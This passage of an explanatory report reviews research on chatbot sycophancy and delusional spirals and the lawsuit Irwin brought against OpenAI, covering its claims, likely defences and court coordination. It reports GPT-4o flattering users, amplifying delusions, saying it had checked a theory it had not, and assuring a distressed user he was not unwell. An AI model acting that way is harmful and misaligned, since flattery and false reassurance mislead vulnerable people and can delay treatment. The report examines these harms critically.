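The best experimental evidence concerns ordinary quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not simply take their side. People who got the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their conviction by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

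People were assigned to the chatbots at random, so these differences are good evidence of cause and effect. But the experiments had no group that received no advice, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people less sure of themselves. Flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which is especially relevant to Irwin because he used ChatGPT to test his theory. However, a slightly inflated view of one's conduct in an argument is very different from psychosis, which no ethical experiment could try to produce.

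Irwin's lawyers quote the abstract of an earlier version almost word for word and wrongly attribute it to "OpenAI's own research". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The error matters because a study by OpenAI would be evidence of what the company knew. This one came out in October 2025, after Irwin had left hospital for the last time, so nobody could have learned of the risk from it in May.

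### What other users' chats show

Researchers have also studied the chats of people who became delusional. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and the paper gives faster-than-light travel as its example. The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. Some form of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's text, but more than 70% according to a figure caption.

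Irwin's published chats look typical of this group. But Moore and colleagues did not compare the group with heavy users who stayed well. If GPT-4o flattered those people just as often, sycophancy alone would not explain why only a minority of users fell ill. The researchers also used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

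*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same logs, or nearly the same, to examine whether the users alone had driven the delusions. In its statistical model, each delusional message from either side raises the odds of further ones, and the effect fades as the conversation continues. The model fitted the data much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

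A typical user's message had about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion if no delusional messages came before it. For 14% of user messages, the chatbot's accumulated influence multiplied the odds by more than 2.7, which would raise that 5% chance to at least 12%.

This is evidence against pure reverse causation, but not proof. A chatbot's message can predict the user's next one without causing it. If a user's mania built up through the night, grand replies at one o'clock would tend to come before grander messages at two, even if the replies had no effect. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors of this kind could distort their model's results. Their labels were also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

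### Tests with simulated users

Simulated patients avoid the ethical problem, but they have no minds for a chatbot to affect. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user moves over 12 turns from loneliness or curiosity to delusion and then towards harmful action. Another model graded the replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it. GPT-4o averaged 1.08, GPT-5 0.42 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 0.26. Grandiose delusions, the kind closest to Irwin's, drew the worst replies, and models did worse when the user disguised the delusion as a reasonable request.

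The scripted user becomes more deluded whatever the model replies, so the test measures how GPT-4o behaves, not how it affects people. It does show that a chatbot built with 2025 technology could have responded much better. Newer models still differ widely. In *DelusionEval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.3 for endorsing delusions and Grok 4.20 scored 62.3.

### Why psychiatrists are cautious

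Psychiatric records provide evidence from outside the chats. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed a large number of case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This shows that clinicians are recording the problem. But all 38 were already psychiatric patients, so we cannot use the count to estimate how often chatbots make healthy people ill.

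The order of events varies between case reports. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with psychosis and had spent six weeks on medication, with limited improvement, before he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot did not start his illness, though it may have interfered with treatment. The title of *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* gives substance use as the main cause and the chatbot a secondary role. Irwin's chatbot use, unlike the 19-year-old's, changed before anyone noticed symptoms. But his family knew little about the chats, and early mania can look like enthusiasm, so the symptoms may have started earlier than they realised.

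Many specialists doubt that "AI psychosis" is a separate condition. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that chatbots continue an old pattern, in which patients in earlier decades believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. On this view, Irwin's belief that an AI was directing him is a modern form of a familiar symptom and does little to explain why he fell ill.

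Carlbring and Andersson do accept that a machine that replies fluently can seem more authoritative or personal than a broadcast, and they consider its tendency to agree hazardous. Irwin asked ChatGPT whether he was unwell, a question a radio could not have answered. If he believed its assurance that he was not, that belief could have delayed his treatment, whatever started the episode.

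## What does the lawsuit claim, and where does it stand?

To win under California law, Irwin must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in causing his illness, but not that it was the only cause or even the main one. Some of his harder problems are legal, starting with whether a chatbot counts as a product.

Irwin's suit is number CGC-25-630811 in San Francisco Superior Court. He is suing Altman and three OpenAI companies: the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that runs ChatGPT and the one that owns GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent him. The two groups jointly filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Relatives of people who had died brought four of them, and Irwin, Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden brought the other three over harm to themselves.

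Irwin's lawyers seem to have reused text from the other suits. The complaint calls Irwin "her" in one place and includes him among "vulnerable minor users" in another, though he was 30. These errors don't damage his case, but several passages about suicide have little to do with him.

### The five claims

| Claim | What Irwin has to show |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | GPT-4o had a defective design that harmed him, however careful OpenAI was |
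| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew about or that the science of the time could have revealed |
| Negligent design | A reasonably careful company would have designed GPT-4o differently |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned its users |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI did business in an unlawful, unfair or misleading way, and this cost him money |

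California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this rule does not cover strict liability. To support strict liability, Irwin's lawyers could therefore show the jury GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores, published while he was in hospital, as evidence that OpenAI could have built a less flattering model.

The negligence claim relies heavily on the launch of GPT-4o. The complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, overruled staff who wanted more time and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. This is also the main reason for suing him personally. But the launch came a year before Irwin's crisis, and OpenAI had changed the model in between. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy in April 2025 came much closer to the crisis, although the company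 had withdrawn that month's faulty update before Irwin's busiest days.

### Was GPT-4o defectively designed?

California has two tests for a design defect, and Irwin needs to satisfy only one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits.

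Irwin's lawyers argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a trusted confidant and then encourage someone during a mental health crisis. They could argue more simply that, although most people know chatbots make mistakes, few would expect one to claim it had tested a paper from every angle if it had not, or to assure a man who was hardly sleeping or eating that he was not unwell "by any clinical standard".

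OpenAI might reply that the test does not apply here. In 1994 the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience, and few jurors know how a company trains a language model. But jurors do know what flattery is, so a court might still apply the test.

Under the risk-benefit test, Irwin must first show that the design caused his injury. OpenAI must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

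Much depends on whether the risks and benefits being weighed are those of ChatGPT as a whole or of the particular features Irwin complains about, such as excessive agreement, memory and the lack of any automatic stop. Hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful, and Irwin himself used it for work for two years without trouble. Excessive agreement has little benefit, and OpenAI itself treats it as a fault. Memory is easier to defend because it saves people from explaining themselves again in every chat. It would help Irwin's lawyers to separate these features, but in the complaint they mostly assert that GPT-4o's risks substantially outweigh any benefits.

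### Could ChatGPT have stopped the conversations?

The lawyers propose a safer design in which the system ends conversations that reinforce delusions. They argue that OpenAI already has the technology, because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, and they quote it declining a request for the whole of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. However, that reply only turns down one request and does not show ChatGPT ending a conversation.

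A delusion is also much harder to detect than a request for a book's text. Someone who wants the text usually names the book, and software can compare ChatGPT's answer with the original, but there is no original to compare a delusion with. A physicist, a novelist and a man in a manic episode could all write that they had found a way to travel faster than light, and the signs that distinguish them, such as lost sleep, may never appear in the chat.

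At ChatGPT's scale, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean the system wrongly cut off about 800,000 people a week. Even when it was right, it might abruptly cut off someone in distress.

By late May, though, Irwin's case was easier to recognize than most. He had described his symptoms and asked whether he was unwell. He had also sent 1,460 messages in two days, a volume that software could detect without evaluating his theory. OpenAI could have slowed him down, shown him a message about sleep, or moved him to a new chat without the accumulated praise. These measures would do less harm than automatic termination if used by mistake, so a jury may find them more reasonable.

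### Would a warning have helped?

According to the complaint, OpenAI did not warn users that they could become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT or that vulnerable people faced special dangers. The admission about mental health in OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 helps Irwin here because it came 16 days before his first burst of messages. OpenAI could argue that the post was itself a warning, but a post on a company website is a poor way to reach someone absorbed in a chat.

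Irwin's lawyers will also need to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the risk of delusions in particular. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge, refused to pause a different suit, about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his view that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By the same reasoning, proof that OpenAI knew about suicide risks would not be enough in Irwin's case.

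Finally, Irwin has to show that a warning would have made a difference. He already suspected that ChatGPT was hyping his work but carried on, so a general notice at sign-up would probably have done little. A message during the May chats that ChatGPT could not verify new physics might have done more.

### The claim that ChatGPT practised psychology

California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Irwin's lawyers argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully because ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence. They say it used open-ended prompts and "clinical empathy" to change his feelings and behaviour.

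The psychotherapy claim looks like one of the weaker arguments in the complaint. The statute defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship", and the complaint leaves out those words when it quotes the definition. Irwin mostly talked to ChatGPT about physics. He also confided in it about his private life, but people confide in friends too. Among ChatGPT's published replies, the closest to a clinician's work is its assurance that he was not unwell.

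A later plaintiff may have a stronger argument, because planning how a patient comes off a drug is much closer to a doctor's job than praising a theory is to a psychologist's. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a case in which parents allege that the chatbot effectively practised medicine when it designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure drug.

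### What counts as a substantial factor

California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, and it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. A plaintiff's unusual vulnerability is no defence, and a defendant who worsens an existing condition is liable for the extra harm.

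Irwin could therefore win even if he was already at risk, or if his mania had begun before ChatGPT made it worse. He would lose if the episode would have taken the same course without the chatbot. The psychiatrist's note from June 2025 supports him on this point, while the relapses during his apparent break from ChatGPT support OpenAI. A jury could also hold OpenAI responsible for only part of the harm, such as the hospital stays in May but not the one in July and August. That would reduce the damages considerably, since the last stay was the longest.

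### What Irwin wants

Irwin is asking for compensation for his financial losses and his pain and suffering, in amounts to be determined at trial. The complaint mentions continuing therapy, a likely change of career and the loss of his home. He also wants punitive damages, for which California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The rest of his case has a lower standard of proof.

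The unfair competition claim matters more as a basis for court orders than for the money it could recover. It can return what Irwin paid OpenAI but cannot compensate him for his illness. At $20 a month, a subscription from March 2024 to August 2025 would have cost about $360.

His lawyers want OpenAI to change its designs to reduce dependency, display prominent warnings, submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor and disclose its internal safety tests every year. They also want it to delete models and training data built from conversations with Irwin and other users without proper safeguards.

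Two other requests are harder to carry out. One would make OpenAI notify a user's emergency contact about suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. This might have helped Irwin's family, who knew little about his chats. But it depends on the same uncertain detection as ending conversations does, and each false alarm would reveal something private to a relative. The other request would prohibit false and misleading advice, but no developer of language models can guarantee that its models will never give any. Irwin's lawyers will also have to explain why newer models need these orders, now that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o.

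### How OpenAI might defend itself

Public reports do not make clear whether OpenAI has filed an answer to Irwin's complaint. Its arguments in other cases are the best guide to what it would say.

One argument against Irwin's claims is that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, his two strict-liability claims fail. He could still pursue his unfair competition claim, and also his negligence claim, since companies that provide services also have a duty of care.

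Some precedent supports OpenAI. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product liability law does not extend to the ideas in a book. But the encyclopedia gave every reader the same text, while ChatGPT wrote its replies for Irwin using what it had stored about him.

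In a more recent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the company's Character.AI chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than ideas expressed in it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

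Conway's decision does not bind a California court, and at that early stage she had to assume the mother's allegations were true. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so an appeals court is unlikely to review her decision.

Her distinction only partly helps Irwin. Training a model on users' approval is a design choice, and so is letting it draw on notes about a user's depression, but the statement that ChronoDrive was a robust theory is an opinion. OpenAI can argue that Irwin is really suing over what ChatGPT wrote, and that the First Amendment protects it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a plaintiff in litigation over a shooting at Florida State University has already had to respond to a free-speech defence. Irwin's best reply is probably to focus on how OpenAI trained and tested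 GPT-4o, and to use the quoted messages as evidence of the result.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. It fits social media posts better than chatbot replies, because ChatGPT composed the praise itself. Stan's article reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, though Conway's ruling did not depend on it.

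OpenAI raised Section 230 anyway in its November 2025 answer to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Like Irwin, the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. The company also said that he had been at risk for years beforehand and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

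Only some of this would work against Irwin. OpenAI could point to his depression after the breakup, but he was an adult, and asking about physics doesn't break any rules. His lawyers also allege that ChatGPT never suggested he consult a mental health professional. The full chat logs would show whether that is true.

OpenAI's terms of use could be a bigger obstacle. According to the complaint, they require arbitration, which would take the dispute out of court, and cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. Irwin's lawyers argue that the terms are unconscionable because the sign-up page mentions them only in faint text above a large black button. But the lawyers describe the page as it looked in October 2025, and Irwin started using ChatGPT in 2023, so they will need evidence of what he saw. A separate California rule may help him, since it prevents a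 company from using a contract to escape liability for fraud or wilful injury.

### One judge for 33 lawsuits

In November 2025 Irwin and the plaintiffs in the other six suits asked California's courts to put their cases and Raine's before one judge. They argued that the cases involved the same product and would face the same defences, and that separate judges might contradict one another. Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) reported in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that by December a judge was considering the request.

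OpenAI supported the request. Adam Raine's father, Matthew, opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for a woman whose son killed her. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) does not give their reasons, but Raine had sued more than two months before Irwin and may have feared delay.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve cases, including Irwin's, be joined as JCCP 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". He also stayed the cases until a coordination trial judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file discovery motions or continue any challenge to the complaints, but they still had to try to resolve existing disagreements over evidence.

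Because this is not a class action, Irwin keeps his own claim and will have to prove that ChatGPT harmed him in particular. But the judge can decide common questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, for all the cases at once, so an early ruling on such a question in someone else's case could help or hurt Irwin.

The judge is now Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. Under its terms, Murphy's stay should have ended when a trial judge was appointed, although Schulman could have ordered a new one. The number of cases has grown quickly, from 19 when the court made one of the plaintiffs' lawyers co-lead counsel (Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*) to 33 on 1 December 2026 (The San Francisco Focal).

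Tech Justice Law (formerly Tech Justice Law Project) filed four more suits with other lawyers on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, mainly alleging that it had no basis for claiming its products were safe. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged.

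By early December 2026, 13 months after Irwin sued, there were no public reports of a trial date or of a ruling by Schulman on whether the claims are legally sound. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that there was no settlement, because the parties could keep one confidential.
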